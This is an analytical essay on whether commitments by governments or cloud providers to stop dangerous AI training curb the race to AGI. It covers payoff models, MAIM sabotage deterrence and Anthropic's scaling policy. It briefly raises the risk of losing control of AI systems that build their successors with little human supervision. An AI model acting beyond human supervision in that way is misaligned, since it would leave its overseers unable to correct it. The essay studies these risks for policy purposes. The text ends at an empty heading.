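# Commitments by governments and cloud providers to stop rivals' dangerous AI training, and their effect on racing

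## How an outside commitment enters a developer's decision to race

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to build it may gain large profits and a lot of power, and a developer can usually finish sooner by giving less of its staff, time and computing power to safety. Racing means cutting safety work in this way in order to be first.

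Some AI developers say they would like to go slower. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But in the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected an outright stop, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason would be much weaker if he expected somebody else to stop them. The question is whether developers in his position race less when a government or a cloud provider commits to intervene against dangerous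 projects, and what happens when it declines to or won't say whether it will.

### Who could intervene, over what, and how

The third party is a government, a group of governments or a cloud provider (a company that rents out the computing power on which developers train their models) that can act against a developer without competing directly with it in the race. This definition excludes the possible "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher (2025) describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, because the American government would itself be racing to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. It also excludes outside evaluators who can discover a dangerous project but have no power to end it. Amodei has invited outside evaluators into Anthropic and likened them to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors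 have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a regulator that is outside the race but does not work by stopping developers. It relies on voluntary participation and pays for safety research out of the surplus from the race.

A commitment to intervene is an advance statement or arrangement that a specified kind of training or deployment will meet a response. The trigger is the observable act or threshold that sets off the response. Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up, according to the Associated Press story carried in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would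 tie the trigger to how far AI systems have taken over AI research, and they propose a milder response of giving companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. A trigger also applies within a particular territory. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive within a given jurisdiction. A threshold that binds only at home does little for a developer worried about a rival abroad.

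Governments can also intervene without having committed to anything. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models after learning that users could get round the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic then suspended both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Townhall opinion piece *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026). Anthropic complained that it wanted a clear statutory process. Congressman Ted Lieu found it awkward that the Commerce Department had to use an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report on his bill to write shutdown procedures into law. Such an action may well change what developers expect next time, but it could hardly have shaped their plans beforehand.

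The mildest response is for a cloud provider to refuse to supply computing power. Stronger responses include legal orders to halt training or withhold a model, and sanctions, such as export controls that keep advanced chips from a foreign developer. Sabotage is more severe, and armed force is the most severe. Barnett and Scher sketch a world in which states hold back each other's projects by threatening to interfere with them, which is close to the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A court order generally has no force in another country, and a cloud provider can refuse only its own customers. Sabotage and armed force can reach developers beyond those limits, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high.

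A third party can commit to stopping dangerous training, decline to do so and in effect tell developers they are on their own, or practise strategic ambiguity by deliberately leaving open whether, when or how it would respond. The White House came close to declining in September 2026, when it had leading AI companies sign a 308-word voluntary accord under which they set up internal teams to monitor themselves, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). But the same administration had acted against Anthropic three months earlier, and the November elections then gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this makes major action by Congress more likely, though the president opposes binding rules and overriding his veto would take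 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. An American developer therefore faces considerable uncertainty about how the government would respond. Nobody created this uncertainty on purpose, but a developer may be unable to distinguish it from strategic ambiguity.

### The race with nobody to stop it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. The game has no third party, which makes it a convenient starting point. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A and the other receives B, so A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of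 being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is close to 0.5, accelerating hardly improves a country's chance of being first, and if x is close to 0, a country that doesn't accelerate when the other does will almost certainly come second.

If either country accelerates, both also suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between great powers.

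Suppose first that the rival is cautious. Caution then yields 0.5A + 0.5B, and racing yields (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtract one from the other, and racing pays exactly when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose instead that the rival races. The country will suffer c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison, and racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive when A exceeds B. In this game, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, however dangerous racing is. The size of the danger affects its best choice only when the rival is cautious. When the inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. When c is the larger term, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable and each side's choice depends on what it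 expects the other to do.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any one round with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn interim returns, C each if both are cautious and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its strategy at the outset, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

As AGI seems closer, p falls and the fraction in front grows. So if the prize outweighs the danger, developers become more tempted to race towards the end, which is also when a third party's response would matter most.

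Not everybody accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma because a race for superintelligence would expose both sides to war and loss of control. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the post calculates that building alone stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10%. Root (2026), in the later RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks for conditions under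 which two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

What a third party has to do depends on how this dispute is resolved. If mutual caution is already stable, the developers need only good reason to expect it of each other, and according to the blog post, an agreement would then, strictly speaking, need no enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer certain of its rival's caution would still race, so someone has to change the payoffs.

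### Adding a chance of being stopped

A third party can influence a developer's decision to race through deterrence or assurance. Deterrence makes racing less attractive to the developer that would be stopped. Assurance reduces what a developer loses by being cautious, because it expects a reckless rival to be stopped. To illustrate both with hypothetical numbers, suppose that A = 100, B = 0, x = 0.2 and c = 10. Suppose also that c falls only on developers that race, which differs from the RAND game.

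Without intervention, two cautious developers get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and its cautious rival gets 0.2 × 100 = 20. If both race, each gets 50 − 10 = 40. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does (70 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 20), so both race and get 40 each, although both could have had 50 by being cautious.

Now let a third party stop each racing project, independently, with probability q, and never stop a cautious one. A stopped project cannot be first but has still paid c.

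Against a cautious rival, a racer gets its expected 80 only if its project survives. If q is the chance that the project is stopped, racing is worth 80(1 − q) − 10, or 70 − 80q. Caution is worth 50, so racing is worth less than caution once q passes 0.25, the deterrence threshold.

If the rival races, a developer that also races has a 1 − q chance that its own project survives. If it does, the developer wins for certain when the third party stops the rival, which happens with probability q, and has an even chance otherwise. Racing is therefore worth (1 − q)[100q + 50(1 − q)] − 10, which simplifies to 40 − 50q². A cautious developer gets 100 if the third party stops the rival and an expected 20 if not, so caution is worth 20 + 80q. The two are equal when 50q² + 80q − 20 = 0, which puts the assurance threshold at a q of about 0.22.

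| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff with no intervention | Payoff when q is the chance of a stop | Payoff at q = 0.22 | Payoff at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Cautious | 70 | 70 − 80q | 52.4 | 50 |
| Cautious | Race | 20 | 20 + 80q | 37.6 | 40 |
| Race | Race | 40 | 40 − 50q² | 37.6 | 36.9 |

Between the two thresholds one developer races and the other does not. Above 0.25 caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

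The last two rows show why the lower threshold has its name. As q rises from 0 to 0.22, the value of racing against a racer falls only from 40 to 37.6, while the value of caution nearly doubles. But this result depends on the enforcer treating both sides alike. If the third party could stop only the rival, the rival's removal would also raise the value of racing, and caution would be the better response to a racer only if q exceeded two thirds. Against a cautious rival, racing would remain the better choice at any q. If instead the third party could stop only the developer itself, as a national regulator might when the rival is abroad, racing against a racer would stop being the better choice at q = 0.4. The developer would then choose caution and get a value of 20, the worst result in the example.

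The thresholds also depend on the other numbers. A further penalty of 20 on any stopped racer lowers them to 0.20 for deterrence and 0.18 for assurance. With the shared c of the RAND game, and assuming that stopping a project also removes its danger, both are about 0.29. It is useful to separate who bears the danger from who wins the prize, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) does in explaining why firms race.

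The value of x matters more. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the thresholds to 0.14 and 0.13. At 0.4 the first-mover term equals c, so a developer facing a cautious rival no longer gains by racing, even with q at zero. For a leader, x may be higher than people commonly assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. An American slowdown would leave them less to follow, so the United States would lose less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests. This is one analyst's estimate, and it fits the symmetrical game only loosely, since the game has no leader.

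### The q that developers believe in

Developers choose before they know whether anybody will stop them, so q in these calculations is the probability of intervention they believe in, not the true one. Credibility here means how strongly they believe that the response would follow once a project crosses the trigger. If a government would certainly act but developers put q at 0.05, racing against a cautious rival looks worth 66, so they race, and the government has to carry out an intervention that a believed threat might have made unnecessary. If a government is bluffing but developers put q at 0.3, both developers choose caution and the government doesn't have to act.

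The two developers can also hold different beliefs. If one puts q at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the first stays cautious and the second races. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, and they say a fuller model should include differing perceptions. Assurance requires more belief than deterrence does, because a developer has to judge what would happen to someone else's project, perhaps in another country.

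The three stances affect these beliefs differently. A credible commitment raises q, a refusal pushes it towards zero, and ambiguity leaves each developer to guess. A developer that thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 should act as if it were 0.25, which is the threshold for racing against a cautious rival. Developers' guesses may differ from the actual chance that a government would notice a dangerous project, act and succeed, though they presumably depend on it.

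There are three competing views of how a threat to stop dangerous training affects racing. The first is that it restrains racing, because a developer or a state that expects intervention has too little to gain from trying to be first. The second is that the threat matters most to cautious developers, who are not its targets. They can slow down if they expect an impartial enforcer to stop a reckless rival, since they no longer have to outrun that rival themselves. The third is that threats make the race faster and more secret, because developers who fear intervention will hide their work and hurry to finish before anyone can stop them.

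## The case that threats restrain racing

The best-known argument for the first view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state aggressively pursues sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would strike back.

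Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, observes that the paper makes two separate claims. It predicts that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence whether or not anyone recommends it, and it recommends making the resulting standoff more stable. A government could believe the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

### Why a state would not accept a rival's monopoly

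If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons faster than others could copy or counter them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think rivals could not tolerate this disadvantage, as they can most military ones. They also doubt that promises would help, because an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Delaney likewise finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it no longer had to fear international pressure.

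The leader may also lose control of the AI it builds, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. Delaney points out that for China, a takeover by an American system would be no better than American domination. So a rival has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the leader to keep control.

Superintelligence might not give its owner this much power. Delaney thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, which could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. But the prediction depends on what governments fear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

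A larger prize also makes racing more tempting, which might seem to defeat the threat. In the numerical example worked through earlier, it raises the deterrence threshold only so far. Write S for the first-mover advantage A − B, and keep x at 0.2 and c at 10. Against a cautious rival, racing stops paying once q exceeds

(0.3 − 10/S)/0.8.

This threshold is 0.25 when S is 100 and about 0.31 when S is 200. It never exceeds 0.375, however large S becomes, because sabotage takes away the prize, so the loss from being stopped grows with the prize. A fixed fine would matter less as the prize grew. The ceiling depends on a cautious state keeping an even chance of coming first. If caution meant certain defeat, a large enough prize would make even a small chance of getting past the saboteurs worth taking.

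### The trigger and the ladder

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that the trigger be an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Peter Wildeford and Delaney had objected that the United States and China are only months apart, too close for either to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make a lead of months insurmountable, and that most leading AI companies are planning for one. They also think a recursion could plausibly lead to a loss of control, since humans would supervise very little of the work.

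Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If it proved too fast, they would use the same monitoring to support an earlier trigger. Their definition of a recursion excludes research in which AI merely assists people, so a government would have to judge when AI had gone from assisting to working autonomously, a boundary Delaney calls fuzzy. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI have arguably begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

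The responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. A state that starts with the milder responses can show its displeasure while there is still time to negotiate, and the rival learns roughly what that state will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threats credible because AI projects are currently vulnerable. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

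They accept that, without further measures, states might strike too early or on bad information. So they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and which security interests they are defending, and to keep discussing the limits with rivals. States would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They would also let others verify what they are doing, for instance by confirming where hardware is and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney, drawing mainly on the original paper, adds that governments could put data centres in remote places so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Delaney also suggests that governments could stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of each project and would have less need of missiles to stop it.

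This would be hard for a government that thinks it is winning to accept, because it would have to deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed. This also assumes that states can tell how far their rivals have progressed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

### When the threatening state is itself in the race

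In most versions of the argument, the state making the threat is also a competitor rather than a third party. If China disables an American project, it removes a danger and also improves its own chance of coming first. American developers may therefore suspect that China would attack them no matter how careful they were.

That suspicion weakens deterrence, because a competitor's threat restrains racing only if the other side believes that caution would spare it from sabotage. Suppose a developer in the earlier example, facing a cautious rival, sees a 0.3 chance of losing even a cautious project to sabotage, while its rival runs no such risk. Caution is then worth 35 instead of 50, and q has to exceed about 0.44 instead of 0.25 before racing becomes the worse choice.

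The threatening state can help by slowing down too. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own projects, the United States would probably escalate. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown.

Russia is the usual example of a state that could threaten AI projects without being a serious competitor. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives Vladimir Putin little chance of getting superintelligence first but expects him to respond if an American monopoly is imminent. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't protect itself by competing. Developers would have less reason to suspect Russia of sabotaging the leaders to win the race, since it could not expect to win that way. Russia could also, in principle,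 threaten both American and Chinese projects.

But Russia has no leading project to slow down in return, so it has less to offer in a bargain. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A threat from a state outside the race could be more even-handed than a competitor's, but also more dangerous.

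### What a threat achieves if the rival races on

Several critics compared MAIM with MAD and found that it lacked dependable retaliation and a reliable way to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, because it works by pre-emption. States would disable a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such an attack is preventive, meaning that it is made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, before the rival has attacked anyone. A developer can weigh the risk of losing its project without knowing who would destroy it.

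The point about attribution holds for stopping a project, but it fits poorly with the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the early steps as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. A government that mistakes sabotage for an accident, or blames the wrong country, won't receive that warning.

They also argue that threats are useful against a state determined to race. This is partly a response to RAND researchers, who say that such a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. Even if nobody attacked it, the state would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research. The most severe threats would apply to an intelligence recursion, so it might choose a less risky method. If it fortified its projects while refusing to negotiate, other states would learn how hostile it was and could justify taking stronger action.

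The cost of protection would slow a company with a fixed budget, because the money would have to come from research. It would slow a government less if that government regarded the race as an emergency and could spend more. Protection also makes a project harder to stop later.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) ultimately hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless those rivals could detect a violation and undo the advantage it brought. They also doubt that states would rush to build verification systems without a strong reason, such as the danger of sabotage. Inspections could then supplement spying and sabotage, and MAIM would only have to hold for some years while states moved to verified agreements.

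Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of Gladstone AI, which has assessed catastrophic AI risk for the American government, expect leaders to reach an agreement for a different reason. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a deadly AI accident would probably push the two presidents to negotiate directly. They agree that the United States should have tools ready to enforce such a deal. But Jeremie Harris said that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today. If he is right, states could rely on threats of sabotage for longer than Hendrycks and Khoja would like.

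### Whether racing serves the racer at all

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, and they treat deterrence as one possible way to deal with a rival that might race anyway. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the payoff numbers matters.

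| Stage of the argument | Both cautious | Racing alone | Both racing | Cautious while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, racing alone is no better than joint caution, and in the last it is clearly worse, which makes the game the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice in every row, by 1 to 0 in the last, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race even if it is certain that its rival would.

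They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 partly because a country facing permanent subordination might sabotage or bomb the leader's projects before the lead grew too large. They raise the value of joint caution from 3 to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would both limit the dangers. This increase combines the two effects, so the table can't show how much threats would achieve without an agreement.

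They think deterrence and cooperation could reinforce each other. Deterrence might provide more time to solve the technical and political problems, and cooperation might let countries make more progress in whatever time they had. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to train dangerous systems without enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs no obvious target.

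Their main worry is that covert means could stop working. Large AI projects will probably become better protected, and their owners may use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If neither cyberattacks nor hidden sabotage could do enough damage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes. A government might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system at a particular site, attack the site and risk a nuclear war. Countries that are weak in cyber operations could reach this point sooner.

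This makes it seem less reassuring that a determined racer would fortify its project, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Fortifying might slow the racer for a while, but it would also leave rivals without the milder responses on the escalation ladder. Under MAIM, states are asked not to fortify their projects too heavily, and a state that had decided to race would have the most reason to ignore that request.

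A race, like deterrence, would increase the risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine which would increase it more. They are uncertain whether governments should pursue deterrence, but they firmly recommend cooperation. In their later paper with Matthew Rendall, they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If so, there is little Chinese racing for an American threat to restrain at present, and a threat might lead China to believe that a race had begun.

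### What Delaney's 25% measures

Delaney puts a number on the prediction that states will sabotage one another's projects. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and he treats each as a single decision-maker, although private companies make many of the important American decisions. His estimate has three parts:

- He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China will probably watch American progress closely, but its leaders may find talk of world domination too speculative.
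- If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He finds the strategic logic strong but thinks that China would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin.
- If both of these things happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans would care more about avoiding one than about dominating other countries, though hawks could still prevail.

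Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 and 0.6 gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his definitions imply that 25% is the chance that China fears disempowerment, its attacks cause a delay of at least six months, and the United States then backs down. The delay requires only the first two events, and the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

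Delaney's 25% estimate also leaves out the result that supporters of deterrence want most, in which the threat alone stops the United States from racing and China never attacks. He mentions this possibility, but it fails his condition about delay caused by attacks because there are no attacks. The estimate is therefore not the probability that threats restrain racing. It also doesn't cover whether a standoff would last for years or make the world safer, which he treats as separate questions.

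Delaney's calculation doesn't require the three premises to be independent, though he says he takes them as "largely independent". Each 60% assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the figures gives the exact probability of all three holding, however closely they are connected. Independence would matter if the 60% figures were overall probabilities, because the chance of all three holding could then be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how the premises were related.

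Whether China attacks effectively and whether the United States backs down are probably related, since Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. Suppose that the two 60% figures are separate estimates that both assume only that China fears disempowerment. Suppose also that China attacks effectively in 80% of the cases in which the United States would back down and in 30% of the others. Effective attacks still occur in 60% of cases overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but they now coincide with an American retreat in 48% of cases instead of 36%. Multiplying by 0.7 gives about 34%. The connection could also lower the total, if attacks serious enough to cause a six-month delay made Americans more determined to fight.

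A reader who commented on Delaney's post multiplied 90%, 95% and 70% to reach about 60%, but described the premises as very highly correlated. The 95% is the probability that China would attempt milder kinds of sabotage, whether or not they cause a six-month delay, so this total and Delaney's measure different events. The reader expects sabotage to delay superintelligence by at most a few years, because training will become easier to hide or defences will improve.

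For a developer deciding whether to race, the 42% is closer to q than the 25% is, although being delayed by six months is not the same as being stopped. If Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, a six-month delay would erase most of the United States' lead. But these attacks are only on American projects. They would give an American developer a reason to fear racing, but no assurance that anyone would stop a reckless Chinese developer.

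## The case that an impartial enforcer frees cautious developers to slow down

If the second view is right, a commitment to intervene helps mostly by reassuring cautious developers. The rules that developers write for themselves offer some evidence, because a company that ties its safeguards to its rivals' behaviour gives some idea of how it would act if somebody restrained those rivals.

### What Anthropic promises, and when

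Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025. Under them, the company would pause training if a new model became too capable for the security it had in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise describe a commitment to pause if the required protections weren't ready. But a footnote made an exception if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

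Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these rules on 24 February 2026 and included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to the news site Firstpost, Anthropic said it dropped the pause commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people believing otherwise.

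Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet. The table shows the old footnote and the three commitments in the July appendix, and how a commitment to stop reckless developers, if believed, would affect each.

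| Provision | When it applies | What Anthropic may or must do | Effect of a believed commitment to stop reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote of May 2025 | A rival passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | It may lower its own safeguards | The exception would seldom apply, so the safeguards would stay |
| Anthropic in the lead (July 2026) | It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead | The clause would apply more often, and a delay could last longer |
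| Careful competitors (July 2026) | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | The clause would apply if the third party stopped every competitor that could not make the argument |
| A better safeguard elsewhere (July 2026) | A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Little or none |

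In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a reckless competitor is close behind. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement. If a third party reliably stopped reckless competitors, Anthropic would either be in the lead or have only careful competitors, and in both cases it has promised to delay if necessary. This is good evidence for the second view, though it covers only one company's written intentions.

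The clauses require a lot of confidence, though. In the payoff example from the first section, a developer becomes cautious once it puts the chance of intervention at about one in four, but those odds are not clear evidence that a rival will fail. A threat of intervention that Anthropic considers possible but unlikely could therefore change its incentives without triggering its promises. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

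The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", even if it judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must explicitly approve the decision. The argument would be much weaker if a government could stop the other systems.

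Caution would also take fewer resources. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally govern all the relevant developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

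These clauses may already matter in practice. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

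In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and thinks the company may have been slow to notice. If a highly capable model is imminent, what Anthropic has promised to do depends mainly on its competitors. It would struggle to show a clear lead because, by Amodei's account, the top American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The promises could also change again, since Anthropic was considering another revision in early November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026).

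### What Amodei asks of governments

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps, which he restates in the November sequel. Companies would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The sequel adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (much the same as an intelligence recursion).

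According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Support from close competitors fits the view that a law would let each of them slow down without losing ground to the others. But they risked little by giving it, since Amodei was asking for a voluntary slowdown and no law yet bound them.

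The usual objection is that a slowdown would help China, and even some people who want a complete halt accept this about a country acting alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Catching up could take longer if Chinese laboratories had less American work to follow, as ChinaTalk's estimate suggests. Still, an American law can reassure American developers about each other but not about Chinese companies.

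Amodei's third step, which combines coordination with export controls, is meant to deal with this. Coordination could give both countries some assurance. Export controls slow Chinese developers whether they are careful or reckless, so the controls give them no reason to be careful. But with the controls in place, an American developer loses less by slowing down.

Assurance about China would also remove only one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. He believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Apart from any concern about reckless rivals, he wants Anthropic to stay near the front because a leading company has more influence on how others behave. He calls this a "Race to the Top" on safety and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

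Critics doubt that Anthropic is waiting for an enforcer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaints, which include $500 billion of computing deals and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. As he reads it, the bill would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems, which seems inconsistent with hoping the government will stop reckless rivals. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that the company's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

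Anthropic's policy shows what the company would be committed to if a third party restrained its rivals, but it can't show how much of the company's haste comes from fear of them.

### What impartiality is worth

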